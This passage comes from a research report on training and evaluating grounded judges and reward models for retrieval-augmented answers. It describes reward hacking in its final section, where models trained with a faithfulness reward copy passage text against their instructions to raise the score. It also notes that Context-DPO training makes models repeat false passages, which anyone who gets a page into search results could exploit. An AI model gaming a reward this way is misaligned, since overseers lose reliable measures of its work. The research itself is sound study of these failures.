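1. *Refusal*: the answer declines if the context lacks the information, and only then.
2. *Faithfulness*: the context supports what the answer states.
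3. *Completeness*: the answer covers everything essential.
4. *Conciseness*: the answer adds nothing unnecessary.

Suppose a railway customer asks how long a refund takes, and the context, section 7, gives no time. Declining to answer ranks above promising five working days. If the customer instead asks how refunds work, both answers should be substantive, and the one that doesn't invent a five-day timeline ranks higher, even if the other is friendlier. If neither invents anything, the one that mentions the €10 fee ranks higher. Length matters only if they are still tied.

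The benchmark has eight categories of about 250 pairs each. Refusal pairs come with either a sufficient or an insufficient context, and the other three criteria each have pairs for question answering and for summaries. Some pairs come from existing human annotations, while in others a language model introduced the defect. For example, to make an answer incomplete, the model removed the sentences tied to some citations and expanded the rest, which kept the length similar.

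Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and had to choose the better answer both times to be marked correct. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Of the 20 models tested in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 55.3%.

Training a model as a judge sometimes made it worse at recognising a justified refusal. When the context was insufficient, Llama 3.1 8B correctly preferred the refusal in 43.2% of pairs, but a Skywork judge built from the same model did so in only 12.0%. When the context was sufficient, the Skywork judge correctly preferred the substantive answer in 60.8% of pairs, compared with 28.0% for Llama. The average of the two scores hardly changed, so the training seems to have taught a general preference for answering rather than a better sense of when the context supports an answer.

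Judges also changed their choices when the order of the answers was swapped, and most did worse with longer contexts. Some of their correct choices were based on the wrong criterion. GPT-4o checked the explanations from six judges, and counting only choices based on the right criterion lowered the judges' accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The explanations were mostly sound for refusal and faithfulness, but much less so for completeness and conciseness.

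A support checker has a different weakness. One called MiniCheck picked the more faithful answer in 83.2% of the question-answering pairs but the justified refusal in only 20.4%, where guessing would give 50%. A refusal repeats little or nothing from the passages, which probably explains its low support score. (Using such checkers as rewards comes up in "When a faithfulness reward teaches copying".)

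### Turning questions into grounded pairs

If general preference data teaches the wrong habits, comparisons based on the context might teach better ones. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, in *RAGferee* (2025), made such comparisons from MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages and reference answers:

1. They discarded the questions that MS MARCO marks as unanswerable, because those seemed too easy. For the rest, they looked up the source documents in a larger collection. If they could not find the document for a passage needed for the answer, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. The documents that remain are often on the right topic, which makes it tempting to answer.
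2. DeepSeek-V3 sorted the questions by subject, difficulty, popularity and how quickly the answer goes out of date. The researchers drew a balanced sample of 50,000, including 5,000 unanswerable ones.
3. Models from seven open families answered the questions from the retrieved material.
4. DeepSeek-V3 labelled whether each answer addressed the question, whether the context supported it, and whether it declined when it should.
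5. For an answerable question, the chosen answer addresses the question and has support. The rejected one either misses the question or answers it without support. For an unanswerable question, the chosen answer declines and the rejected one attempts an answer.

The "factuality" label records whether the context supports the answer, so it measures what this report calls faithfulness. No label rewards style, completeness or brevity. The researchers balanced how often each model's answers were chosen or rejected, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising which model wrote an answer.

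This produced 5,000 pairs, a tenth of them about refusals. Coman and colleagues trained four reward models with between 7 and 24 billion parameters on 4,000 of the pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The table compares the percentage scores of the smallest and largest models with those of general judges on ContextualJudgeBench.

| Category | o1 | SFRJudge 70B | Skywork 27B | RAGferee 7B | RAGferee 24B |
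|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refusal, sufficient context | 96.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Refusal, insufficient context | 48.4 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 66.4 | 81.6 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 | 60.8 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 40.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 53.4 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
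| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 73.3 | 76.5 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 36.1 | 49.6 | 53.7 | 57.0 |
| Overall | 55.3 | 51.4 | 59.7 | 70.0 | 75.2 |

The first row matters because o1 and SFRJudge compare two answers and must be right in both orders, while the other three models score each answer separately and would be right half the time by guessing. It is therefore fairer to compare the RAGferee models with Skywork's 27B reward model, which was trained on 80,000 general pairs. The largest RAGferee model beats it by 15.5 points, and the 7B model beats it by 10.3.

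RAGferee's lead over the much larger judges is less certain. Coman and colleagues trained versions that compare two answers, as o1 does, and these scored 46.8% to 53.9%. Only the 14B version beat SFRJudge 70B, and none beat o1.

Nearly half of the 15.5-point gain comes from justified refusals, about a quarter from concise answers to questions, and only a fifth from the two faithfulness categories. Completeness barely changed for questions and fell for summaries. The gain in conciseness is a little surprising, since the pairs were not ranked by conciseness. Perhaps a reward model is less biased toward long answers if its training never rewarded length.

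Training without the context lowered the overall score to between 52% and 57%. This shows that a set of preferred answers is not enough by itself. It doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the passages, though, because the researchers also stopped using the support label to choose the pairs.

The result reversed on another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, where general reward models scored 67% to 74% and the RAGferee models 59% to 63%. When Coman and colleagues removed the passages, the general models lost about four points and the RAGferee models gained three to eight. They conclude that the benchmark mostly tests general preferences and that its passages are often unhelpful. The general models' small loss supports this. But RAG-RewardBench also covers citations and conflicting sources, which the RAGferee pairs were not designed to teach, so the RAGferee models may have scored lower because they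 are worse at those.

### Refusals in criminal law

In September 2026, Franzone, Noël and colleagues repeated the exercise for law in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They first tested 15 open models and three specialist judges on 373 held-out pairs from ContextualJudgeBench. They then used DPO to train seven models on the benchmark's other 1,600 pairs and 940 legal pairs.

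The test of the open and DPO-trained models used log-probabilities instead of asking for a verdict. A model was right if it assigned the better answer a higher log-probability, given the question and the context. Guessing would give 50% in every category. Ministral 8B, in the last two columns, did best after training.

| Category | Open models | Skywork 8B | Selene 8B | SFR-Judge 8B | Ministral 8B before DPO | Ministral 8B after DPO |
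|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, sufficient context | 74.4–93.0 | 70.0 | 88.6 | 56.8 | 74.4 | 93.0 |
| Refusal, insufficient context | 20.0–36.0 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 78.0 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 66.0–78.0 | 66.0 | 76.0 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 45.5–59.1 | 60.0 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Completeness, questions | 24.0–40.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
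| Completeness, summaries | 29.8–48.9 | 46.0 | 38.3 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 44.7 |
| Conciseness, questions | 78.6–92.0 | 37.3 | 88.0 | 98.0 | 82.0 | 96.0 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 63.4–92.6 | 38.8 | 64.1 | 85.0 | 76.9 | 84.6 |
| Overall | 54.3–62.0 | 46.3 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 | 72.7 |

Before training, no model exceeded 62% overall. When the context was insufficient, every open model scored the attempted answer higher in at least 64% of pairs, and Skywork did so in 98%. The high scores for conciseness and low scores for completeness are partly due to the scoring method, which favors short answers because each extra word lowers an answer's log-probability.

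DPO raised Ministral's score on justified refusals by 48 points, but its faithfulness score rose by only 6 points for questions and did not rise for summaries. Each category has about 50 pairs, so 6 points is about three pairs. The other six trained models scored between 42% and 68% on justified refusals and between 72% and 78% on faithful answers to questions, a range that the untrained open models had already reached. The training mostly taught the models when to decline, and did much less to help them detect an unsupported clause in a substantive answer such as the railway one. The comparison with the untrained judges also favours the trained models, because they were trained on pairs from the same benchmark.

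Franzone and colleagues read 40 of the trained Ministral's errors. In 28%, the model preferred an unfaithful answer in a long pair, often a fluent one that closely followed the structure of the context. More than half were completeness errors.

The legal pairs came from 100 questions about a handbook on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question appeared with the relevant passage and nine distracting ones, or with ten distracting passages. Four models answered, and an AI judge labelled the answers. In more than three quarters of the resulting pairs, the preference depended on whether the model should have answered at all. At first, training on the legal pairs alone raised Ministral's score on the legal test only from 59.3% to 61.9%, while training on general grounded pairs raised it to 67.6%.

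Length was a likely reason. Justified refusals averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers 104, which could obscure the difference in grounding. The researchers had a model lengthen the short answers, and training on the new pairs together with the general ones brought the score to 84.9%. But they also rewrote the test pairs this way, so the trained model might partly have learned to recognise the rewritten text.

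A test on US housing law shows why an overall score can mislead. Before training, Ministral scored 54.2% by preferring "yes" almost every time. It was right on all the questions whose answer was "yes" and on 0.3% of those whose answer was "no". After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions, so it had at least begun to distinguish them.

### When grounding is one rule among many

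A developer may want one judge to enforce a whole rulebook. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that this makes judges more lenient. Six judges checked 500 conversations against a list of 57 rules and, separately, against each rule. The rules came from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

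In one conversation, an exhausted parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant gave a dose and added that in the parent's position it would "probably try it for a few weeks". Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when its prompt contained only the rule against giving regulated advice, but when the prompt contained all 57 rules, it considered the same problem and found none.

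Depending on the judge, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant change in how often the judge found a breach, almost always towards leniency. The share of conversations where the verdict on the whole list contradicted the separate verdicts also grew, from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Part of that growth occurs because a single breach in the separate checks counts as a breach of the whole list, so a longer list gives more chances for one stray verdict. This doesn't affect the comparison for individual rules.

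Leniency can be reasonable. "Be concise and conversational" and "Be thorough but efficient" favor different lengths, so a judge that sees both has reason to forgive a long answer. There are no correct verdicts to show whether it should. But the judges also became more lenient about rules that the Model Spec does not allow users or developers to override, such as staying within an agreed scope of action.

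The list has no rule about staying within supplied documents, so applying this result to grounding is an inference. The inference is plausible because all six judges became more lenient on one of the closest rules, "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors". If a railway company's judge had one rule on grounding and fifty on tone, format and safety, it might detect the five working days but not penalize them because the answer did so well on the other rules. Training on its scores would then teach the assistant that such clauses are acceptable.

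Making judges go through the rules one at a time in a single response reduced contradictions for three of the six judges and increased them for two. Training worked better. When Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma 4 31B for giving a verdict on the whole list that matched its earlier separate verdicts, contradictions on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Checking grounding in a separate call would keep the other rules out of that judgment, but it would require more calls. It also would not fix every error, since accuracy rose only slightly when Xu and colleagues gave judges only the criterion that mattered for a pair.

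### Do better judges train more faithful models?

Choosing the better of two finished answers is a different task from teaching a model to write one. Coman and colleagues did not use their reward models to train other models, Franzone and colleagues did not test the answers their tuned models write, and Liao and colleagues leave the effect on trained models to future work. Two other studies did test this effect.

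The earlier one, *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment* (Naseem, Xu and colleagues, 2024), describes a reward model with only 435 million parameters, trained without new human labels. Most of its training pairs came from data on whether one text follows from another. Two examples that shared a text but had opposite labels became a chosen and a rejected answer. Other pairs came from giving a large and a small model the same document and question, and treating the large model's answer as the better one.

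Naseem and colleagues then used PPO to train Mistral 7B Instruct with this reward. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts for correctness and helpfulness, and preferred the trained model's answers to the original's. The best version also beat two other models by 7 to 9 points, one trained with a general helpfulness reward and the other with a support checker. With 300 comparisons, a lead of that size could be due to chance.

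Example answers show how the three rewards differ. Asked for the water temperature at the mouth of an English river, the model trained for general helpfulness answered "15 degrees Celsius", which was not in the document. The model trained with the grounded reward replied that the document did not give the temperature. Asked how the sperm whale got its name, the model trained with the support checker recited facts about the whale's size instead of answering the question.

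In the same study, the reward model that was best at detecting unsupported text did not produce the best trained model. The best trained model came from adding the pairs from large and small models to the text-entailment pairs, and GPT-4 preferred it to the version trained with text-entailment pairs alone by 62% to 23%. But that addition made the reward model worse at detecting unsupported text, lowering its score on a standard benchmark from 83.1 to 80.7 (where 50 is guessing). Using every kind of pair gave the best detector, at 84.3, but improved the trained model only modestly. A reward model's accuracy on a support benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which trained model a judge will prefer. This doesn't show that better detection is useless for faithfulness, because GPT-4 was judging helpfulness as well as correctness.

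Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *OpenGenAlign*. They collected 33,000 pairs of responses across three tasks: answering questions, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarizing news. OpenAI's o3 chose the better response in each pair based on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and (for questions) attribution, with most weight on the first two. An 8B reward model trained on these pairs agreed with o3's choices on 85.9% of new pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best general reward model.

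They then trained two Llama models with PPO, once with each reward model. The table shows how often o3 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Model trained | General reward model | Grounded reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.6% | 81.1% |

The more accurate reward model clearly produced the better model, as judged by o3. But o3 also labelled the preference pairs used to train this reward model, so some of the gain may reflect preferences peculiar to o3. The labels are not arbitrary, since journalism graduates and students agreed with them 81% of the time. The win rate also combines four qualities, so an answer could win by covering more of the context while inventing just as much. Zhang and colleagues report no separate hallucination rate. Training with the grounded reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on HotpotQA, a set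 of questions that require several documents, from 38.3% to 48.1%, but that score measures whether answers are correct, not whether they are faithful to the context.

It is therefore still unclear whether a more accurate grounded judge produces a more faithful model. Researchers could repeat the comparison between the two reward models and have people, or a support checker not used in training, count the unsupported claims in answers from the model trained with each. They would also need to count refusals and omissions, because a model could reduce its unsupported claims just by declining to answer more often.

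## Training that rewards following the supplied context

Preference optimization can also make a model more faithful if the chosen answer in each pair is the one the context supports. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed this by changing only the pairs and keeping the ordinary DPO loss.

### Passages that contradict the model's memory

When a passage agrees with what a model has memorised, nobody can tell from the answer which of the two the model used. Bi and colleagues therefore built a data set, ConFiQA, in which the passages contradict well-known facts:

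1. They took facts about 5,042 popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, because models have probably memorised these. One fact is that Kyiv is in Europe.
2. A GPT-4 model wrote a description of each subject, about 100 words long, that mentioned the fact.
3. Software replaced the key term with another of the same type wherever it occurred, so "Europe" became "South America".
4. The GPT-4 model wrote a question about the fact, such as "What continent is Kyiv located in?"

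The finished passage describes the real Kyiv, with its cathedral and its Golden Gate, but puts it in South America. The chosen answer is "Kyiv is located in the continent of South America." The rejected answer is the same sentence with "Europe". Both come from a fixed template, so the model can learn which answer is better only from the passage, not from tone or length.

ConFiQA has 6,000 questions about a single altered fact. Its other 12,000 questions require combining two to four facts, such as identifying the country where the film *Gully Boy* was made and then that country's currency. One fact in the chain is altered in 6,000 of these questions, and every fact is altered in the other 6,000.

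The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer before and after DPO. Answers that also mentioned the true fact or denied the false one did not count.

| Model | Single fact | Chain, one altered | Chain, all altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 45.4% → 54.3% | 38.8% → 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 30.6% → 54.6% | 21.7% → 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 21.7% → 48.7% | 14.1% → 46.7% |
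| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 21.7% → 61.2% | 10.0% → 54.9% |

Bi and colleagues report these as average relative gains of 35% for Llama 2, 78% for Llama 3, 151% for Mistral and 280% for Qwen2, although the figures in the table imply nearly 100% for Llama 3. The percentages mostly reflect how low each model started, since all four averaged between 58% and 66% across the three sets after training.

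The models also improved on altered passages from Natural Questions, which were not in the training data. The share of answers containing the passage's claim rose from 51–61% to 89–98%. Natural Questions is a better test of transfer than ConFiQA, because Bi and colleagues do not explain how they separated ConFiQA's training and test questions. But the altered passages in the two data sets are quite similar, and Goyal and colleagues found that training on altered biographies did not help with altered sayings.

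Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same chosen answers changed the ConFiQA scores by about two points at most. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT cannot teach this skill well, but such a small change on the type of question used in training suggests that their SFT run barely altered the models. They do not report the learning rate for that run. In the two-way experiment described earlier, SFT on grounded tasks nearly doubled Vicuna's faithfulness on longer answers.

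### What the tests for side effects covered

Bi and colleagues used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, without any passages, to check whether the trained models had lost ability. Scores hardly changed for Llama 3 and Qwen2 and fell by up to about two points for Llama 2 and Mistral. The trained models were also better at answering a question when told to assume a related changed fact, such as that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada. When the prompt included one worked example, training raised accuracy on this task by 5 to 21 points.

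These results don't support the broader claim that the training preserves the models' ability to generate text. Choosing between options on TruthfulQA requires no writing, and Bi and colleagues did not test fluency. The chosen answers used in training are stiff template sentences, so a trained model might well write more stiffly.

The measure of faithfulness is also narrow because it records only whether the model picked the passage's answer over its own, not whether it added anything the passage didn't say. If section 7 set a fee of €25 and the railway assistant had memorised €10, this training would help it write €25 but might not stop it from promising the money within five working days.

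### Learning to trust false passages

Every preference pair in this training rejects the true answer. A model cannot learn when to disregard a passage from these pairs, because disregarding the passage is always treated as wrong in ConFiQA.

Before this training, Llama 3 was given a passage saying that Hikaru Nakamura wrote *The Silmarillion*, and it answered that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote it, "not Hikaru Nakamura". After training, it named Nakamura without comment. Another passage credited the music for *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer but later praised "Williams' music", because the software that swapped the names had missed two mentions of the real composer. The trained Llama 2 still answered Dan Romer. It had learned to ignore both its own knowledge and signs in the passage that something was wrong.

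Repeating a document's false claim is correct when the task is to summarise the document, as in Zahraei and colleagues' rebuilt pairs. But ConFiQA uses questions such as who wrote a book or where a city is, and people who ask such questions usually want the truth. The scoring counts an answer as a failure even when it openly corrects the false claim.

How much this matters depends on how often retrieval returns false documents. If a company controls its own rulebook and keeps it up to date, it needs a model that follows the rulebook over its memory. On the open web, anyone who can get a page into the search results could get the model to repeat false claims. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method extensively in ordinary retrieval. An obvious improvement would be to add training pairs in which the passage is visibly unreliable and the chosen answer notes the conflict.

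### Rewarding a model's own grounded answers

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. The main task was to read a heart patient's hospital record and list five likely diagnoses, each with a paragraph of reasoning. They trained on 3,700 patients and tested on 1,000 others. The context is mostly the patient's own record, so false passages are less of a concern than in ConFiQA.

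The model wrote eight answers per patient, and GRPO reinforced the better ones according to this reward:

r = r_f + r_c + 2 · (r_g + 1)/2

- r_f is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise.
- r_c is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match one of the patient's recorded diagnoses, as measured by text similarity.
- r_g measures grounding and runs from −1 to 1.

To compute r_g, a support checker compares the reasoning for each diagnosis with one section of the record at a time, such as the imaging report, together with the patient's main complaint and history. Each comparison's score is the probability that the text supports the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts it. The score furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, becomes the diagnosis's score, and r_g is the average over the top three diagnoses. Checking sections separately keeps the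 checker from having to process a long record all at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer gets two of three diagnoses right and has a grounding score, r_g, of 0.8. Its reward is 1 + 0.67 + 1.8 = 3.47. Another answer gets all three right, but its reasoning contradicts the record, so its r_g is −0.6. Its reward is 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.40. The first answer receives the higher reward because it is better supported, although it is less accurate.

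For comparison, Tamo and colleagues trained models with DPO on 2,292 pairs of answers. Each pair contained the best-grounded and worst-grounded of eight different models' answers for the same patient, chosen without regard to whether the diagnoses were correct.

The table shows faithfulness and diagnostic F1, which combines precision and recall for the top three diagnoses. *Faithfulness* here is the share of correct diagnoses whose reasoning the record strongly supports, so it does not measure unsupported reasoning behind wrong diagnoses.

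| Model | F1: before | DPO | GRPO | Faithfulness: before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.0 | 38.7 | 54.5 | 72.5% | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 39.7 | 53.9 | 56.6% | 76.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.2 | 46.3 | 46.8 | 66.0% | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 47.9 | 49.3 | 56.3% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.2 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 63.1% | 77.7% | 69.0% |

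DPO and GRPO both made every model more faithful without making any less accurate. The contrast between them is sharpest for Llama 3.2 3B, whose F1 barely changed after DPO but rose 17.5 points after GRPO. That gap is not typical, since GRPO's lead in F1 was under two points for all three Gemma models. DPO also produced the more faithful model in three of the five cases, by a wide margin for two of the Gemmas.

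Supervised fine-tuning did worst. The training examples were answers in which at least two of the top three diagnoses were both correct and well supported, yet four of the five fine-tuned models became less faithful. Gemma 3 27B's faithfulness fell from 63.1% to 45.7%, and its F1 fell from 52.2 to 36.6. Like the small model that copied long lists of EU provisions, these models seem to have learned to imitate the form of grounded answers without learning how to ground them.

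### Why the two methods gave different results

Tamo and colleagues argue that the source of the answers made the difference. In the DPO pairs, the chosen answer often came from another, sometimes much larger, model. The chosen and rejected answers therefore differ partly in who wrote them, and a 3B model may learn to imitate the larger model's style without being able to reason as well. Lin and colleagues' biographies went wrong in a similar way. GRPO compares eight answers written by the current version of the model being trained, so it reinforces only answers the model can already produce, and the comparisons stay current as the model improves.

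This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because GRPO's reward included correctness, which wasn't a factor in the DPO pairs. When Tamo and colleagues removed the grounding score and rewarded only format and correctness, Llama 3.2 3B reached an F1 of 57.5, higher than with the full reward. The reward for correct diagnoses therefore probably explains most of the difference in F1. A fairer test would run DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by the same combined reward. Tamo and colleagues also suggest building pairs from a single model's answers.

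The paper also attributes DPO's higher faithfulness on Llama 3.2 3B mainly to a drop in the number of correct diagnoses. Its figures don't support this, because the share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 37.9% with DPO and to 61.6% with GRPO.

The checker that supplied the reward also measured the results, so some of the improvement could come from the models learning its quirks. Tamo and colleagues repeated the measurement with a different checker. Faithfulness still rose for all five GRPO models, by 1.0 to 15.5 points, though the gains were generally smaller.

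In a second test, on US bar exam questions, GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's faithfulness from 32.8% to 67.6%. Accuracy went from 57.3% to 60.7%, a difference well within the margin of error on 173 questions. This test did not include a DPO comparison.

### Training one quality at a time

The DPO pairs in EvidenceRL ranked whole answers by a single score. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *PA-RAG*, instead built separate pairs for each quality they wanted and trained on them in sequence. They began with SFT on 58,858 answers that ChatGPT had written from documents. A support checker had tested every citation, and software had replaced those that failed and removed those that added nothing. Three rounds of DPO followed:

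- *Informativeness.* The prompt contains only useful documents. The chosen answer includes every expected fact. To get a rejected answer, the researchers hid some of the documents from the model so that it left something out.
- *Robustness.* The prompt mixes useful documents with four useless ones, two of them on the right topic. The chosen answer is one written without the useless documents, and the rejected one is an incomplete answer that the model wrote with them present.
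- *Citation quality.* The prompt includes the answer up to a faulty citation. The chosen continuation is the corrected citation and the rejected one is the faulty citation.

In the last kind of pair, the two texts are identical except for the source number, so the training signal targets exactly the part that is wrong.

The informativeness pairs reward detail, which did great damage in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Here, though, the details are in the documents supplied in the prompt, so a model can learn to include more of them without inventing anything.

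The next table shows Llama 2 7B's results at each stage on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions also used in ALCE. The fluency score, MAUVE, measures how closely the answers as a whole resemble human-written text.

| Stage | Expected facts included | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.6% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 80.1 |
| SFT | 38.0% | 75.7% | 70.2% | 85.0 |
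| + Informativeness | 44.0% | 77.7% | 68.3% | 83.9 |
| + Robustness | 46.4% | 75.3% | 71.6% | 84.8 |
| + Citation quality | 46.2% | 77.7% | 76.8% | 85.4 |

Most of the improvement in citations came from SFT rather than preference optimization. DPO mainly added facts and then made the citations more precise. Fluency, as measured by MAUVE, did not decline, but MAUVE compares collections of texts and could miss a change that a reader would notice in a single answer. The same checker repaired the training citations and graded the results, which probably inflates the citation scores.

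When Wu and colleagues skipped the informativeness stage and applied robustness training straight after SFT, the share of expected facts fell from 38.0% to 25.9%. They attribute the drop to the model learning to ignore documents indiscriminately because it had not yet learned to use them well. Adding the informativeness stage afterwards raised the share to 44.7%, close to the 46.4% from the usual order. Mixing the two kinds of pairs in one stage gave only 33.7%, worse than SFT alone, even though mixing different kinds of data had worked well in the experiments on instruction following and factuality.

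SFT on the chosen answers from the first two DPO stages also performed poorly. The share of expected facts rose slightly after training on the informativeness data, then fell to 32.2% after the robustness data, while DPO on the same material reached 46.4%. The rejected answers apparently provided a useful training signal that the chosen answers alone did not.

PA-RAG also gives some reason to doubt that a model has to learn from its own answers. Llama 2 7B produced the rejected answers and ChatGPT produced most of the chosen ones, but the same pairs improved Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B about as much as Llama 2 7B. All three models had first gone through the same SFT, which may have made their writing similar enough for the pairs to work on all of them.

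### Whether faithfulness costs accuracy

The most direct test of this question comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions that require several documents, some of which are distractions. In the fullest format, the model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons from them and gives an answer. GRPO then maximises

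R = R_format + R_citation + R_answer + R_faith

Each part runs from 0 to 1. R_citation is 1 if the model lists exactly the right documents, 0.5 if it gets some right and 0 if it gets none. R_answer is 1 if the answer matches the reference. R_faith is the share of four yes-or-no checks that an AI judge marks as passed: whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it stays within the listed documents, whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and whether the cited documents support the claims.

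Liu and colleagues ran the training with and without R_faith. These are the results for the 7B model in the fullest format, on three sets of questions. Faithfulness is the share of responses the judge considers consistent and supported overall.

| Questions | Accuracy: before | Without R_faith | With R_faith | Faithfulness: before | Without R_faith | With R_faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8% | 51.5% | 53.1% | 58.5% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
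| HotpotQA | 56.5% | 62.5% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.9% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

Adding the faithfulness reward raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points and faithfulness by 1.5 to 2.3 points in all 12 combinations of question set and format. But its effect is small compared with that of the other rewards. On MuSiQue, the rewards for format, correct documents and correct answers had already produced 23.5 of the 25.4 points gained in faithfulness. Liu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so chance could account for part of such small differences.

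The same judge supplied R_faith and measured faithfulness, so the scores may partly reflect the model learning to satisfy that judge. On 500 MuSiQue responses, the judge's individual checks agreed with those of two human annotators 93% of the time (κ = 0.78), which makes the scores more believable but doesn't rule this out.

Smaller models behaved very differently. In two of the formats, the trained 0.5B model got no answer exactly right on any question set, yet the judge rated 84% to 92% of its responses faithful. When trained to give only an answer, the same model got 24% to 37% of the questions right. A response can therefore be rated faithful and still be useless, so developers need to track accuracy as well as faithfulness. Conversely, in the format without a document list, the 3B model's accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 17.4% to 31.9% while its faithfulness fell from 38.5% to 0.8%, apparently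 because it stopped producing the required format.

In EvidenceRL, however, adding the grounding score to the reward lowered F1 by about 3 points for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B and by 5 for Gemma 3 12B, compared with rewarding only format and correctness. One possible reason is that EvidenceRL gave grounding twice the weight of correctness, while Liu and colleagues weighted all parts of the reward equally. The difference in tasks may matter more. In a question set like MuSiQue, the documents contain the answer, so reading them carefully helps the model get it right. But a patient's notes may only weakly support the recorded diagnosis, so a model that requires strong support will sometimes miss the correct one.

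### Comparing an answer with and without its source

All of these rewards need a judge or a checker to assess support. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, used the model's own probabilities instead. If a document really contributes to an answer, the answer should become much less likely when that document is missing. For a question q, documents D and an answer y, they define

E(y) = log P(y | q, D) − min log P(y | q, D without d)

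The minimum is over the documents d that the training data marks as supporting, so E(y) measures the loss of the most important one. The reward is

R = E(y)/√T if E(y) > τ, and 0 otherwise

T is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by √T keeps the model from getting a higher reward just for writing a longer answer, and the threshold τ filters out differences too small to be meaningful.

Suppose the railway assistant states the deadline and the €10 fee in 25 tokens, and the log-probability of this answer is −5 with section 7 and −25 without it. Then E is 20 and the reward is 20/√25 = 4. Now suppose the assistant adds an invented clause about five working days, whose 11 tokens are equally likely with or without section 7. E is still 20, but the reward falls to 20/√36 ≈ 3.33, even though nobody checked the clause.

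The penalty depends only on length, so a harmless 11-token greeting would receive the same penalty. A supported fact would also receive little reward if the model could state it without the document.

Tan and colleagues point out that their reward can favour "faithfully wrong" answers, which accurately repeat an error in a document. To prevent this, they rescale R from 0 to 1 within each group of answers and multiply it by a correctness score, so that a wrong answer gets a reward of zero. This requires knowing the right answer, so it can be used only in training and not to identify unreliable passages when the finished model is in use.

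Two Qwen3 models trained with GRPO scored more than 3 points higher on PRGB with the new reward than with conventional rewards for correct answers and citations. PRGB replaces real facts with placeholders so that models can't answer from memory. It counts correct answers but not unsupported additions, so the gain shows that the models used the documents better, not necessarily that they invented less. The reward also has a loophole, because few answers depend on a document as heavily as a word-for-word copy of it (see "When a faithfulness reward teaches copying").

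## When a faithfulness reward teaches copying

A sentence copied from the context is almost always supported, so copying is an easy way to raise any score that counts supported sentences. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) found in *Faithful or Extractive?* that several methods for making summaries more faithful did not consistently beat a control that copied to the same degree. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues showed that the problem can become much worse when such a score is the reward in reinforcement learning.

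Their models answered questions from one to five retrieved passages. The instructions in the prompt were to give a complete answer in the model's own words, or to state that the passages did not contain one. Copying therefore also violated these instructions, but the reward did not measure that.

### Why copying raises the reward

The reward, R, is the share of an answer's sentences that a support checker accepts. The checker accepts a sentence if it puts the probability that the passages support it at 50% or more. Pham and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sentence:

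- A *copied* sentence has at least half of its words in runs of five or more consecutive words that also occur in the passages.
- An *authored* sentence is any sentence that is not copied.
- A *vacuous* sentence is one that the checker accepts even when it sees only the question. If the question is about a song, "The song was released" is vacuous.

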